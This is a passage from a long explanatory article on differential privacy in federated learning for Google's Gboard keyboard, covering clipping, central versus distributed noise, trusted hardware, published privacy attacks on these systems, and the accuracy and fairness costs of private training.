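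The newer system could, in principle, also choose uploads at random and regain amplification by sampling. It does not yet get this benefit because Google can see which encrypted uploads go into each round, but not their contents. Daly and colleagues suggest that the trusted hardware could shuffle the uploads, or load more than it needs and secretly use only some of them. Researchers have worked out the mathematics for combining sampling with cancelling noise. *Scaling up the Banded Matrix Factorization Mechanism for Differentially Private ML* (2024) reports that BandMF with amplification beat every other method in every setting it covers, and *Privacy Amplification for BandMF via b-Min-Sep Subsampling* extends the analysis to random selection with a minimum separation.

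### Choosing the clip norm

The clip norm C has no effect on ρ but does affect the model. If C is too low, clipping shortens most updates and distorts their average, because the longest updates shrink the most. If C is too high, the server adds more noise than it needs to.

The simplest option is a fixed value. McMahan and colleagues tried clipping the whole update at once and clipping each of the network's 11 blocks of parameters separately, with a limit of C/√11 per block so that the whole update could not exceed C. Without noise, any C between 10 and 20 had little or no effect on how fast the model learned. With noise, a C of 10 to 12.6 worked well early in training, but after 4,885 rounds a C of 7.9 did better. Lowering C in this way does not weaken the privacy guarantee as long as z stays the same.

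Adaptive clipping sets the clipping threshold C automatically. Along with its update, each phone sends one bit that records whether the update was shorter than the current C. The server adds noise to the count of shorter updates and adjusts C until about half of the updates are shorter. In Gboard's version, if 70% of the updates in a round are shorter than C, the server multiplies C by e^(−0.2 × (0.7 − 0.5)), or about 0.96.

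The extra bit reveals a little more about each phone, but with a cohort of 6,500, the server can keep the same overall guarantee by raising the noise multiplier for the updates from 7 to only 7.0004. The tree calculation assumes that C stays the same while the tree is in use, so the server can change C only when it starts a new tree. Gboard's version does this at round 128 and every 1,024 rounds after that. These restarts are a bigger drawback than the extra bit because each one complicates the privacy accounting.

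Xu and colleagues found that a fixed clip norm produced models that were as good as, or slightly better than, those from adaptive clipping, and that it was more reliable with large cohorts. For a British English model, adaptive clipping started with a small C so that heavy noise would not wreck the model early on, and it eventually caught up with fixed clipping. A German model trained with adaptive clipping learned nothing in the first 1,000 rounds. The team now uses adaptive clipping mainly in smaller tuning runs, with cohorts of 500 phones. For the British model, the adaptive estimate settled at a value that led the team to fix C at 5.

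## Who adds the noise and who has to be trusted

In Gboard's older production system, the server draws the noise, adds it to the sum of the phones' updates, and keeps enough of a record to cancel part of the noise in later rounds. Whoever runs the server can therefore subtract the noise or look at the sum before the noise is added. The ρ that Google reports for such a model limits what other phones and later users can learn about a person, but not what Google can learn.

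To protect people from the operator as well, either the phones must add the noise themselves or the server's program must run on hardware that hides the computation from the operator. Google has used both approaches in products.

### Central, local and distributed noise

In central DP, the server adds noise with standard deviation zC to the sum of the clients' clipped updates, where z is the noise multiplier and C is the clip norm. In local DP, each client adds that much noise to its own clipped update before sending it. This gives each update the protection that central DP gives only to the sum, so the client does not have to trust the server or the other clients.

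The drawback of local DP is that the sum contains a full draw of noise from every client. The variances add, so with M clients the standard deviation of the noise in the sum is √M × zC. For Gboard's usual cohort of 6,500, that is about 81 times the noise of central DP. Local noise in the average shrinks in proportion to 1/√M, so matching central DP with 6,500 phones would take 6,500², or about 42 million, phones in every round. The largest population that Xu and colleagues list for a Gboard model is 16.6 million.

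Distributed DP splits the noise among M clients. Each adds noise with standard deviation zC/√M, so the total has standard deviation zC, the same as in central DP. With 6,500 phones, each phone's noise has about 1/81 of the total's standard deviation. That is too little to protect an update on its own, so the server must not see individual updates, and secure aggregation hides them.

The three clients from earlier held 7, 12 and 5, and the server added noise with a standard deviation of 24. If the clients add the noise themselves, each draws from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 24/√3, or about 14. Suppose they draw −9, 11 and 4. Their noisy values are then −2, 23 and 9, which they mask as before, and the server recovers the sum of 30 without learning the true total of 24.

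| Arrangement | Who adds the noise | Noise in the sum of 6,500 updates | Protects against | Relies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central DP | The server | zC | Other clients and later users | The server's operator |
| Local DP | Each client, in full | 81zC | Everyone, including a malicious server | The software on the client's own device |
| Distributed DP | All clients, in small shares | zC | Also an honest-but-curious server | Secure aggregation and enough honest clients |
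| Central DP in a TEE | A published program on isolated hardware | zC | Also the server's operator | The chip's maker and whoever can physically reach the machine |

### Why the noise comes in whole numbers

The masks in secure aggregation are whole numbers that wrap round at a fixed limit, so they can only hide whole numbers. A phone could add bell-curve noise and then round the result, but the sum of thousands of rounded values does not exactly follow a bell curve, so the simple formula for ρ does not apply to it. Rounding only the finished total would be harmless post-processing, but each phone has to round before the server adds the values.

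The phones therefore round their updates and then add whole-number noise. Hartmann and Kairouz (2023), in *Distributed differential privacy for federated learning*, describe two distributions that Google analysed for this noise. The discrete Gaussian gives each whole number a probability proportional to the height of a bell curve at that point. The Skellam distribution is the distribution of the difference between two random counts. Skellam noise from many phones adds up to Skellam noise, which makes the total easy to analyse, whereas the sum of discrete Gaussian noise is only very close to a discrete Gaussian.

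Rounding can also make an update longer, and the noise has to be large enough for the longest possible update. For example, an update with a million entries of 0.001 each has length 1. To keep the average right, a phone might round each entry up to 1 with a probability of one in a thousand and down to 0 otherwise. About a thousand entries then become 1, and the length grows to about 32. In the worst case, every entry rounds up and the squared length grows by a factor of a million, the number of parameters.

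Google fixes this by multiplying the update by a large number before rounding. Multiplying by 1,000 turns each entry in the example into exactly 1, so rounding loses nothing. But larger numbers are more likely to reach the limit where the arithmetic wraps round, so the phones also apply a random rotation, which spreads any unusually large entry across all the others. With both steps, 12-bit whole numbers, which wrap round at 4,096, were enough to match the accuracy of central DP in Google's tests.

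### Missing shares

When a client drops out, the sum loses its share of the noise along with its update. If a tenth of the cohort drops out, the noise in the sum has 10% less variance, and ρ for everyone else rises by 11%. Clients have the same effect if they add no noise or tell the server what noise they added.

A simple remedy is for each phone to add more than an equal share of the noise. If the protocol can finish with two thirds of the cohort, each phone can add enough that two thirds of the shares reach the target. When nobody drops out, the standard deviation of the total noise is then about 1.22 times the target, and the excess can make the model less accurate. Google also limits dropouts by tuning how long the server waits for slow phones.

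A further disadvantage of distributed noise is that phones cannot easily cancel it between rounds. A phone that added noise in round 5 would have to return in round 6 to subtract part of it, but Gboard's phones normally wait days between turns. Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Federated Computations*, give this as one reason models trained with distributed noise lag behind those trained with central noise. The alternative, amplification by sampling, would require hiding from the server which phones took part.

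### Smart Text Selection

Android's Smart Text Selection predicts how much text a user wants to copy. If the user presses one word of a street address, it can select the whole address. Google began training the feature's models by federated learning in 2021 and later added distributed DP. Hartmann and Kairouz describe the result as the first deployed system to give all user data a formal privacy guarantee before an honest-but-curious server could see it.

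Each phone clips its update, adds its share of noise and sends the result through secure aggregation. The statistics that engineers use to monitor training also go through secure aggregation, and an isolated part of Android enforces this on the phone. A newer version of the protocol made larger cohorts practical because the work for each phone now grows with the logarithm of the number of phones in the round, rather than in proportion to it.

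The guarantee is weak. Hartmann and Kairouz put ε in the hundreds, and even an ε of 100 allows the probability of an outcome to change by a factor with 44 digits, so the proof on its own would rule out almost no attack. To see whether so little noise had any effect, the team used a test called Secret Sharer, which measures how strongly a model has memorised particular training examples, called canaries. The trained model ranks each canary against alternatives that were not in the data, and a memorised canary comes near the top. Compared with training under secure aggregation alone, even small amounts of noise pushed the relevant canaries more than twice as far down the ranking. This is evidence about only one feature and one kind of test.

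Hartmann and Kairouz also acknowledge that a malicious server could bypass the guarantee by tampering with the exchange of public keys or by filling the cohort with fake clients that add no noise.

### A cohort of fakes

*Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy* (Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that uses fake clients. It needs no flaw in the cryptography, because the server already chooses who joins each round and what model they receive, and it can register new devices. For one round, the server selects a single real phone and fills every other place with devices it controls, which send zeros and add no noise. Secure aggregation then correctly returns the sum, which contains only one person's update and that person's small share of the noise.

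Suppose Gboard used distributed noise with z = 7 and a cohort of 6,500. A phone's privacy loss in one round would normally be ρ = 1/(2 × 7²), or about 0.01. If every other phone in the cohort were fake, only the real phone's own share of the noise would protect it, and ρ would be 6,500 times as high, or about 66. The results with and without a particular update from that phone would then lie more than 11 standard deviations apart, so the server could tell almost without error whether the phone had sent it.

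Boenisch and colleagues went further and recovered training examples. A neuron in the first layer multiplies each input by a weight, then adds up the results and one more adjustable value, its bias. For a single picture, the gradient for a weight equals the gradient for the bias multiplied by that weight's input. If a pixel has a brightness of 0.6 and the bias gradient is 0.5, the weight gradient is 0.3, and dividing 0.3 by 0.5 recovers the pixel's brightness. Normally many pictures activate the same neuron, so the division yields a blend of them. The malicious server therefore sends out a model with "trap weights", chosen so that each neuron responds to very few pictures.

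Noise blurs what the server recovers, but the trap weights also make the same image appear in several neurons, sometimes as many as 70 of the layer's 1,000. The server can group similar reconstructions and average them, which cancels much of the noise. In tests on film reviews, matching each noisy result to the nearest word in the dictionary often recovered the original sentence.

In one experiment, 50 clients each held 20 small colour pictures. When every client but the target was fake, the server could isolate most of the target's pictures (Boenisch and colleagues give the share as 87% in one place and 95% in another). The share was 40% with ten genuine clients, 13% with thirty and zero with forty. The attack therefore depends on control over who joins the round. Google researchers showed that adding devices is feasible by placing 189 of their own in Gboard's training as an experiment.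 Boenisch and colleagues also suggest that two or three colluding employees might be enough, and a server that misbehaves in only a few rounds would still produce a good model.

The main reconstruction tests used a noise multiplier of only 0.1, at which a client's ρ is 50 after a single round even when everybody is honest. In the tests with 100 clients, the target's share of the noise, relative to the clip norm, was about a ninth of what a lone Gboard phone would add in the example above. Pictures and sentences would be harder to recognise at Gboard's noise level, but a ρ of 66 still provides no meaningful guarantee.

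Checking that every client has followed the rules would not help either, because the server's own devices could compute correct updates and add real noise, and the server could still subtract both. A phone also can't easily detect that the model has been altered, because it sees only occasional versions and doesn't know how the other clients' data should have changed them. Boenisch and colleagues conclude that people should take part only if they trust the server or add the full local noise. They also consider trusted hardware, which would stop a server from tampering with the model, but warn that it leaks information through side channels.

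### Moving the noise into trusted hardware

Google's newer Gboard system, which Daly and colleagues described in September 2026, uses central DP, so one program adds the full noise to the sum. Google runs that program in trusted execution environments (TEEs) built on AMD and Intel server chips. The chip encrypts the program's memory and keeps out the rest of the machine, including the hypervisor, the software that runs many customers' programs on one data-centre server.

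In this system, phones no longer compute updates. They upload encrypted training data once, and the whole training run happens on the server. A phone must therefore know before it uploads anything what will happen to its data. Two tools make this possible. A *fingerprint* is a short number computed from a piece of software, and any change to the software produces a different one. An *attestation report* is a statement, signed with a key that only the chip should hold, that gives the fingerprint of the software it is running. Together they link the phone to the training program:

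1. Google writes the training program and puts its full text into an access policy, along with the fingerprints of the software that will run it. It publishes the policy in a public log to which anyone can look up entries and from which nobody can quietly delete them.
2. A key management service, which runs in its own group of TEEs, creates a public key for encrypting data and a private key for decrypting it.
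3. The phone checks that the public log contains both the software of the key service and the access policy. If so, it encrypts its data with the public key, ties the data to that policy and uploads it.
4. When training starts, a main TEE asks the key service for the private key. The service compares the chip's attestation report with the policy and releases the key only if they match.
5. The main TEE checks the reports of any helper TEEs in the same way before sharing work with them. Only noised models leave the TEEs unencrypted.

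The program's text is public, so an outsider can read how it clips contributions, draws noise and calculates ρ. Daly and colleagues print an example policy with a line that stops the program if ρ exceeds 0.58. The outsider can also compile the published source code of the supporting software and compare the result's fingerprint with the one in the policy.

The older system offered no such check. Users could inspect the software on their phones with a lot of effort, but they had to trust that Google added the noise on the server.

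Fake clients are much less useful to an attacker here, because the full amount of noise is added however many clients are real, and the operator cannot see that noise. A phone alone among 6,499 fake clients gets the same ρ as it would in an honest cohort, instead of one 6,500 times as high. The noise can also cancel between rounds, since one program draws all of it and can store what it needs in encrypted form.

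Google may still want to keep part of its processing secret, such as the way it prepares each person's text. Eichner and colleagues, who designed the architecture this system builds on, point out that the guarantee holds whatever a person's data looks like. A secret function can therefore alter the data before clipping without weakening the proof. But it must process one person at a time and keep no data from one person to the next. A function that read a thousand people's data could replace all of it with copies of one person's, and each copy would be clipped separately, as if it came from a different person.

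Two parts of the chain are weaker. An auditor can establish which program runs, but somebody has to read that program and notice any mistakes. Google also supplies the software that makes the checks on the phone. Eichner and colleagues note that phones rarely have suitable TEEs and that app makers may keep parts of their apps secret, so Google relies on publishing the source code of the checking component. They suggest that phones could also require a signature from an independent auditor, although Google's production system did not use this option when they wrote.

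### Why a crash must not release a round twice

When a long training run crashes and restarts, the program would normally repeat some of its work. Repeating a round can break the differential privacy guarantee, because the noise would be different the second time. Someone who held two noisy versions of the same sum could average them, which would halve the variance of the noise and double ρ. An operator who could force a hundred repeats could increase ρ a hundredfold.

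Reusing the same noise would be no safer if the operator could choose the data. The operator could run the round with and without a person's data, then subtract one result from the other to cancel the noise and recover that person's exact contribution.

The system therefore controls what may leave the TEE, and when. Daly and colleagues give the example of a program that trains for 1,000 rounds, saves its progress in encrypted form after each round, and releases a noised model every ten rounds. If it crashes during round 206, it may resume from the progress saved after any of rounds 200 to 205. Nothing has left the TEE since the model from round 200, so nobody can compare two versions of a later round. It may not resume from round 199, because it would then repeat round 200 and release a second model for that round.

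To enforce this, the key service keeps a record of which saved progress goes with the latest release. The main TEE can release a model only if the service updates that record in the same step. An operator could not use an old copy of the saved progress because it would no longer match the record. The key service is a group of TEEs that must agree on the record, so restarting one of them does not erase it.

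### What the new system achieved

The first gain was that the model could learn from more people's typing. When Google trained a Japanese model on the older system, only 8.5 million phones contributed, partly because each phone had to stay available until it had finished training. With the newer system, Google collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them. Nearly all the available phones that had not uploaded by then had no suitable text.

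Both runs lasted 3,000 rounds with 6,500 contributions per round, or 19.5 million contributions per run. The older system had to use each phone 2.3 times on average. The newer system had 17.8 million uploads, enough for about 2,700 rounds before any had to be reused. It also removed the older system's bias towards phones that were often available.

The newer system also needed less noise because it spaced each phone's turns further apart. It reached ρ = 0.232 for an English model with a noise multiplier of 5.16 instead of 9.54. At that lower multiplier, the older system would have had a ρ of about 0.79. An attacker who accepts a 1% false-positive rate could then detect a phone's participation at most 14% of the time, compared with at most 5% for the newer system.

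Google then tested an English model on real users, with 3.5 million phones in each arm. The best model from the newer system had a ρ of 0.215, against 0.641 for the production model. Typing speed and the rate at which users changed Gboard's suggested words held steady. Training took three weeks instead of two months.

Both figures assume the same noise method, so the threefold improvement does not come from a better algorithm for cancelling noise. The test shows that users did not notice the change to a much more private model, but it does not show that the model was better. Daly and colleagues tried only one configuration for each model, so further improvement may be possible. None of the models had more than ten million parameters, and whether the approach works for much larger ones depends on running TEEs with graphics processors and moving data between machines faster.

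### The raw data leaves the phone

McMahan and colleagues designed federated learning so that people's messages would stay on their phones, but the newer system uploads them. In 2024, Google researchers proposed a definition of federated learning that no longer depends on where the computation happens. It requires that clients keep control of their data, which programs may use it, and how those programs anonymise the results. Critics could fairly say that the researchers changed the definition to fit the new practice.

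The reply is that keeping data on the phone does not protect it by itself. The older system sent updates that the server could read, and Suliman and Leith reconstructed typed sentences from updates like these. The newer system sends more revealing data, but encrypts it so that the operator cannot read it unless the hardware's protections fail. Users can still opt out. The decryption keys also expire, which makes the uploads unreadable. In one of Daly and colleagues' examples, keys last 30 days, so if phones uploaded over six days, training would have to finish within the remaining 24. Expiry is enforced only on a best-effort basis, partly because a TEE has no clock that it can fully trust.

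The reply succeeds for the operator's ordinary access, because an engineer at Google can no longer see a person's contribution by looking at what arrives. But a failure would now be more serious, because an attacker who compromised the newer server could read what people typed, whereas the older one would have exposed their updates.

### How far the hardware can be trusted

The strongest objection is that the chips can leak information through side channels, such as how long a program takes to run or which parts of memory it reads. In *SNPeek*, Zhang, Cheu and colleagues (2025), researchers at Google and the German research centre CISPA, measured such leaks on AMD's SEV-SNP, one of the two TEE technologies in Google's system. They tested the code that Gboard uses to discover new common words. It runs inside a TEE, where it counts what people typed and adds noise to the counts.

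The noise protects the published counts, but the operator can also watch the program run. In a simplified version of the code, the researchers submitted 99 copies of one web address and then the target's entry. The program then had one item if the target sent the same address and two if not. A simple classifier told the two cases apart every time from the pattern of memory use. The researchers then added a random number of dummy items, about 200 on average at a strict setting. This protected the stage that adds the noise but not the earlier stage that counts the entries.

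Training a network probably leaks less than counting words, because it does much the same arithmetic whatever the sentence, but it probably still leaks something. For example, looking up a word in a network's first layer usually means reading a part of memory that depends on the word. Daly and colleagues acknowledge side channels as a limitation but report no measurements of them. Chip makers treat leaks through memory and cache patterns as the application developer's responsibility. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *TDXRay*, found that most users of Intel's equivalent technology also leave these leaks out of their threat model.

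An attack on attestation would be worse, because the whole chain depends on it. If an operator could forge a report, a program of its own could pose as the published one and collect the decryption keys. Three groups of researchers demonstrated forgeries in 2026:

- Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the secret from which the first generation of SEV-SNP chips derives its signing keys, using software alone. They could then forge a report for any firmware version, so a rule that accepts only recent firmware would not stop them.
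- A team at ETH Zurich gave a malicious program the fingerprint of a harmless one on a recent AMD chip, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). The same flaw let them read a protected program's memory in all 1,000 attempts. AMD has issued a firmware fix and planned to send server makers a further update in December 2026.
- De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, built a device for $159 that fits between a server and its memory and makes chosen writes disappear. With it, they forged reports on Intel's technology. Fitting it takes a few minutes of physical access, after which software does the rest.

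Daly and colleagues do not say which generations of chip Google's servers use, so it is unknown whether any of these attacks would work against those servers. All three require control of the machine. An outside hacker would rarely have that control, but the operator does, and the hardware is supposed to keep the operator out.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) points out that a guarded data centre makes physical attacks harder, and that a robust hardware fix is not realistic for now. Guards help against thieves and rogue technicians, but not against the company that trains the model if it also owns the data centre and employs them. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to the technology, states that users have to trust whoever hosts the machine not to tamper with it physically.

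Eichner and colleagues argue that privacy fails only if the hardware has a weakness and someone inside the company also exploits it. This improves on the older system, where the operator could read updates without exploiting any weakness. The access policy also sets a minimum firmware version, so the key service can refuse chips that lack the latest fixes. The argument is weakest when the company as a whole decides to cheat or a government compels it to.

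Google's researchers expect new side channels to keep appearing, and some have started to add cryptography on top of the hardware. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes a form of secure aggregation in which each phone sends one encrypted message and small committees of phones can decrypt only the noised total. The server runs the protocol inside a TEE, but even the TEE never has access to an individual's data. Google is introducing the protocol for statistics about an Android safety feature. It cannot simply replace the newer Gboard system, because it computes sums and training a network on uploaded text requires far more than addition.

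### The operator sees which uploads each round uses

The operator fetches the encrypted uploads from storage, so it knows which ones go into each round. This does not weaken the published guarantee, because the calculation of ρ already allows for an attacker who knows when each person took part.

Google loses amplification by sampling. The program could regain some of it by loading more uploads than it needs and secretly choosing among them. If it loaded 13,000 and used a random half, a round's ε would fall from 0.1 to about 0.05, by the sampling formula from the previous section. The program would have to load and decrypt twice as much data. The choice would also have to stay secret from an operator who can watch the program's memory, so any privacy gained this way would depend on closing the side channels first.

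## What the noise costs in accuracy

All of the noise ends up in the model, whether a server, the phones or a sealed program adds it. How much accuracy the model loses depends largely on the ratio of the noise multiplier to the cohort size.

### More noise than signal

Take a clip norm C of 5, a noise multiplier z of 7 and a cohort m of 6,500, which are typical of the Gboard models that Xu and colleagues trained. The smallest of those networks has d = 2.4 million parameters. The server adds noise with a standard deviation of zC = 35 to every entry of the summed update, and dividing by the cohort leaves 0.0054 per entry. The length of the whole noise vector is then about

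zC√d / m = 0.0054 × √2,400,000 ≈ 8.3

The average of the clipped updates has a length of at most 5, which it reaches only if every phone's update has length 5 and points in the same direction. The noise is therefore longer than any average update the phones can produce in a round. With a cohort of 500, the noise would have a length of about 108.

Training still works because the phones' updates partly point the same way, while the noise is spread randomly over 2.4 million directions and typically moves the model by only 0.0054 in each. The noise does harm because the loss curves upwards around a good model, so each of these small shifts raises the loss a little.

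Agreement between the updates from different rounds also helps. If each round's noise is independent and the average updates share a common component of length 0.5, then after T rounds the model has moved 0.5T in the useful direction, while the accumulated noise has length 8.3√T. The two are equal after about 280 rounds, and after 2,000 rounds the useful movement is 1,000 and the noise 373. With a cohort of 500, they would not be equal until about 47,000 rounds. Gboard's noise partly cancels between rounds, so it builds up more slowly than independent noise.

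The component common to users' updates shrinks as the model approaches its best version, but the noise stays the same size. In McMahan and colleagues' experiments on Reddit posts, every level of noise eventually made the model less accurate than one trained without noise.

### Computation instead of accuracy?

McMahan and colleagues concluded from those experiments that, given enough users, private training needs more computation but loses almost no accuracy. Their non-private model, trained with 100 users per round, predicted the next word correctly 17.62% of the time. Private training with 5,000 users per round needed about 60 times as much computation and reached 17.49%.

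| Expected cohort | ε with 763,430 users | ε with 100 million users | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, without noise | No guarantee | No guarantee | 17.62% |
| 5,000 | 4.6 | 1.2 | 17.49% |
| 1,667 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 17.04% |
| 1,250 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 16.33% |

The private accuracies are estimates, because full runs would have taken too much computation. The researchers trained with 100 users per round and added as much noise to the average as a larger cohort's average would have had. To check this shortcut, they trained one model with 100 users and another with 1,250 at the same noise level, and the accuracy curves were almost identical.

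The table supports the claim only when there are many users. With 763,430 users, lowering ε from 4.6 to 2.0 reduces accuracy by more than a point. That is still less than the 2.5 points McMahan and colleagues lost in another experiment by training on public social media posts instead of text closer to what people type on phones. Private training can therefore be more accurate than ordinary training if its data is closer to what people type. But the ε values assume that users are chosen uniformly at random, which is not possible with phones.

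Gboard is a better test because its guarantees do not need random selection. Xu and colleagues compared a cohort of 500 with a noise multiplier of 0.54 against a cohort of 6,500 with a multiplier of 7. Both settings leave the same noise in the average. On more than three language tasks, the larger cohort learned faster at the start and ended with similar or slightly better accuracy. It needs 13 times as many phones per round, but the total ρ falls roughly 13-fold.

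The team then tested the finished models on real users, against whatever model Gboard had been using before.

| Next-word model | ρ | Detection limit | Change in share of suggestions picked | Previous model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, US, with secure aggregation | 0.25 | 5.3% | −0.30% | Non-private network |
| Portuguese, Brazil | 0.45 | 8.4% | +0.18% | Non-private network |
| English, India | 1.14 | 21% | +0.19% | Non-private network |
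| German, Germany | 0.48 | 8.9% | +8.28% | Word-sequence counts |
| Portuguese, Portugal | 1.86 | 35% | +3.99% | Word-sequence counts |

*The detection limits are for a 1% false-positive rate.*

For the large languages, users barely noticed the change to private training. Google's 2026 test found the same at ρ = 0.215. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the noise, because the private models also had the advantage of pretraining on public text. In Portugal, with about 0.83 million phones, the new model was better than the old one but had a much weaker privacy guarantee. Google used the same noise level for every language, so the shortage of phones raised ρ.

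Accuracy can also keep improving after the main measure has stopped. The model for Spain predicted the next word as well as its predecessor after 1,240 rounds. Google continued to 1,900 rounds because Smart Compose, which reuses the model, was still getting better. Smart Compose offered suggestions 4.2% more often than with the previous model at round 1,240, and 9.5% more often at round 1,900.

### Losses that more phones do not cure

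Clipping distorts the average even without noise. Suppose nine phones compute the update (3, 0) and a tenth computes (0, 30). Their average is (2.7, 3). With a clip norm of 5, the tenth update shrinks to (0, 5) and the average becomes (2.7, 0.5), which points in a very different direction. With 900 phones of the first kind and 100 of the second, the noise in the average would be 100 times smaller, but the clipped average would still be (2.7, 0.5). Raising the clip norm to 30 would remove the distortion but make the noise six times as large.

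Differences between clients' data make the accuracy loss worse. *Belt and Braces*, a review of federated learning with differential privacy in *Communications of the ACM*, lists skewed client data as a source of poor models on its own. Skewed data also makes the average update smaller relative to the noise. If 6,500 updates each had length 5 but pointed at right angles to one another, their average would have a length of only 0.06.

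More local training improves the trade-off between privacy and accuracy, up to a point. McMahan and colleagues note that larger updates resist noise better and that fewer rounds can mean less privacy loss. In their tests, federated averaging gave a better trade-off than sending a single gradient step per round. But once an update reaches the clip norm, extra steps can change only its direction. If a phone's owner types unusually, those steps may turn its update further from other users' updates.

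The length of the noise vector grows with √d, where d is the number of parameters. At Gboard's settings, it would be 13.6 for a network with 6.4 million parameters and 170 for one with a billion. The noise on each parameter stays the same, but a larger model has more parameters for it to disturb. In a post for NIST, Near and Darais describe this less exactly as larger models needing more noise.

Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, found that the learning rates and other settings that worked best without noise often worked badly with it, so private training needs its own tuning. But each tuning run on private data also reveals some information about that data, and Xu and colleagues left their tuning runs out of the reported ρ. Those runs used cohorts of 500. If the noise multiplier was 0.54, taking part in a single round would give a phone ρ = 1/(2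 × 0.54²), or about 1.7, nearly seven times the total for the US model in the table.

Counting tuning against the privacy budget would leave less for the final run, which would then need more noise. Tuning probably leaks much less than the worst-case figure. Demelius and colleagues cite attacks that recovered hardly anything from the choice of settings unless the attacker controlled part of the process. Tuning on public data avoids the problem, as long as the public data resembles the private data.

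### Who loses most

In the clipping example, the phone with unusual data lost five sixths of its influence. Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov showed in 2019 that groups of people can lose influence in the same way. They trained classifiers on faces and on tweets, and private training reduced accuracy most for the groups with the fewest examples. Those groups produced longer gradients, so clipping cut them more. Later researchers found unequal accuracy losses even with small imbalances in group size and loose privacy guarantees. A majority group can lose the most accuracy if its data is more varied and its gradients are longer.

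In 2023, de Oliveira and others argued that the accuracy gap between groups need not appear if developers tune the settings for private training. Demelius and colleagues tested this on six datasets, including records of income, bar exam results and re-arrests, with an ε of 5 per record. With the settings that suited ordinary training, private training lowered overall accuracy on all six datasets and widened the gap on four. Retuning narrowed the gap on three datasets and closed it on one. A variant of clipping that scales every gradient by the same factor, to preserve their average direction, did not reliably help either.

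Whether private training widens the gap between groups also depends on the measure. On the income data, it widened the gap in accuracy but not in AUC. *Does Privacy Always Harm Fairness?* (2026) argues that the direction of the effect depends on the data, and that noise can sometimes reduce a disparity. However, *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) reports gaps that narrowed only because every group did worse. In the same tests, one under-represented group in the re-arrest records lost up to 49% of its utility.

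Noise alone can produce an accuracy gap between large and small groups. Noise of 10 is a 0.2% error in a count of 5,000 people, but a 20% error in a count of 50. *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) found that minorities lost more when each group was modelled separately under strict privacy, and attributes this to the same kind of difference in signal-to-noise ratio.

Adaptive clipping may add to the harm, because the clip norm falls as most people's updates get shorter, and the updates that stay long are then cut more. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) proposes a minimum clip norm, which raised accuracy for the class on which the model performed worst.

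Most of this evidence comes from classifiers trained in one place with a guarantee per record, so it applies only by analogy to models trained on phones. Google trains separate Gboard models by language and country, so Portugal's phones are not outnumbered by Brazil's 16.6 million in a shared model, but their own model has a weaker privacy guarantee. Speakers of a dialect within US English have no separate model, and average accuracy over all users could hide a loss among them.

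McMahan and colleagues looked for one such loss. They suspected that noise would bias predictions towards common words, since rare words get fewer updates. They found little difference until the noise was heavy enough to damage the whole model, and even then the bias was no greater than in other models of the same quality.

### Starting from public data

Pretraining a model on public text leaves it less to learn from private data. Xu and colleagues pretrained each Gboard model, without noise, on public web pages in its language. The models then needed about 1,000 fewer rounds of private training to reach the same target accuracy at the same noise multiplier. For the US model in the table, another 1,000 rounds would have let each phone participate four times instead of two and at least doubled ρ. Further pretraining eventually stopped improving the final model.

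The main objection to pretraining on public web pages is that they may contain private information. Somebody may have posted another person's address or medical history without permission, and the guarantee for phone users does not protect that person, because private fine-tuning does not erase what the model memorised earlier. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) warn that calling such a model private creates a false sense of security, especially if anyone can download its parameters.

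An alternative is to add noise from the start of training, as Google did with VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters. It was trained on 13 trillion tokens (words and word fragments) of mostly English text. Its guarantee is ε ≤ 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. A document could enter the training mix up to seven times, and each copy counted as a separate sequence, so repeated documents have weaker protection than ε ≤ 2.

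Each training step used about 518,000 sequences on average, with a noise multiplier of 0.61. By the formula above, the length of the noise was only about 4% of the clip norm, compared with 167% for Gboard. The loss of accuracy was still large. VaultGemma scored 39% on a test of choosing the most likely ending to a passage, while the non-private Gemma 3 model of the same size scored 61%. On trivia questions, VaultGemma scored 11% and Gemma 3 scored 40%. The loss may be large because hundreds of thousands of gradients from unrelated texts largely cancel, leaving an average far shorter than the clip norm. Sinha and colleagues liken VaultGemma's performance to that of non-private models from about five years earlier.

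Keeping private information out of public data is possible but takes a lot of resources. For a keyboard model, a less demanding compromise is to pretrain on text whose authors agreed to its use, if there is enough of it.

### Training fewer parameters

Fine-tuning can also update only some of the network's parameters. If private training changes only 1% of them, the norm of the noise vector is about a tenth as large. Near and Darais cite work by Li and others in which language models fine-tuned with differential privacy came close to non-private accuracy.

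That may hold for a skill the model mostly has already, but less so for new facts. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a six-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles using LoRA, which freezes the network and trains a small set of added parameters. They then had the model write articles from their titles and used a second model to check each claim against the original article.

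| Model | Correct claims, articles on AI | Correct claims, articles on science |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuned without noise | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Fine-tuned, ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned, ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

The articles on AI covered products that did not exist when the original model was trained. After fine-tuning at ε = 8, the model had learned nothing measurable about these products and made false statements about them. The noise flattened its probabilities, making wrong words more likely. Human raters agreed that the private model made more unsupported claims, though they often disagreed with the automatic checker about individual ones. Ramesh and colleagues also found that the usual measure of a language model's error could improve under private training while factual accuracy fell, so developers who track only that measure could miss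 the problem.

In another experiment, the team invented facts and varied how often each appeared. A small pretrained network trained without noise learned facts that it saw once in each of 15 passes through the data. Trained with noise at ε = 13 or below, it failed to learn even facts that it saw 60 times per pass. The threshold is specific to this small setup, and larger batches should lower it. Part of the failure is intended, because a model that reliably repeats something found in one person's data has not protected that person. The accuracy loss affects facts that many people share but few write down, such as a rare side effect of a drug.

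### Finding more people

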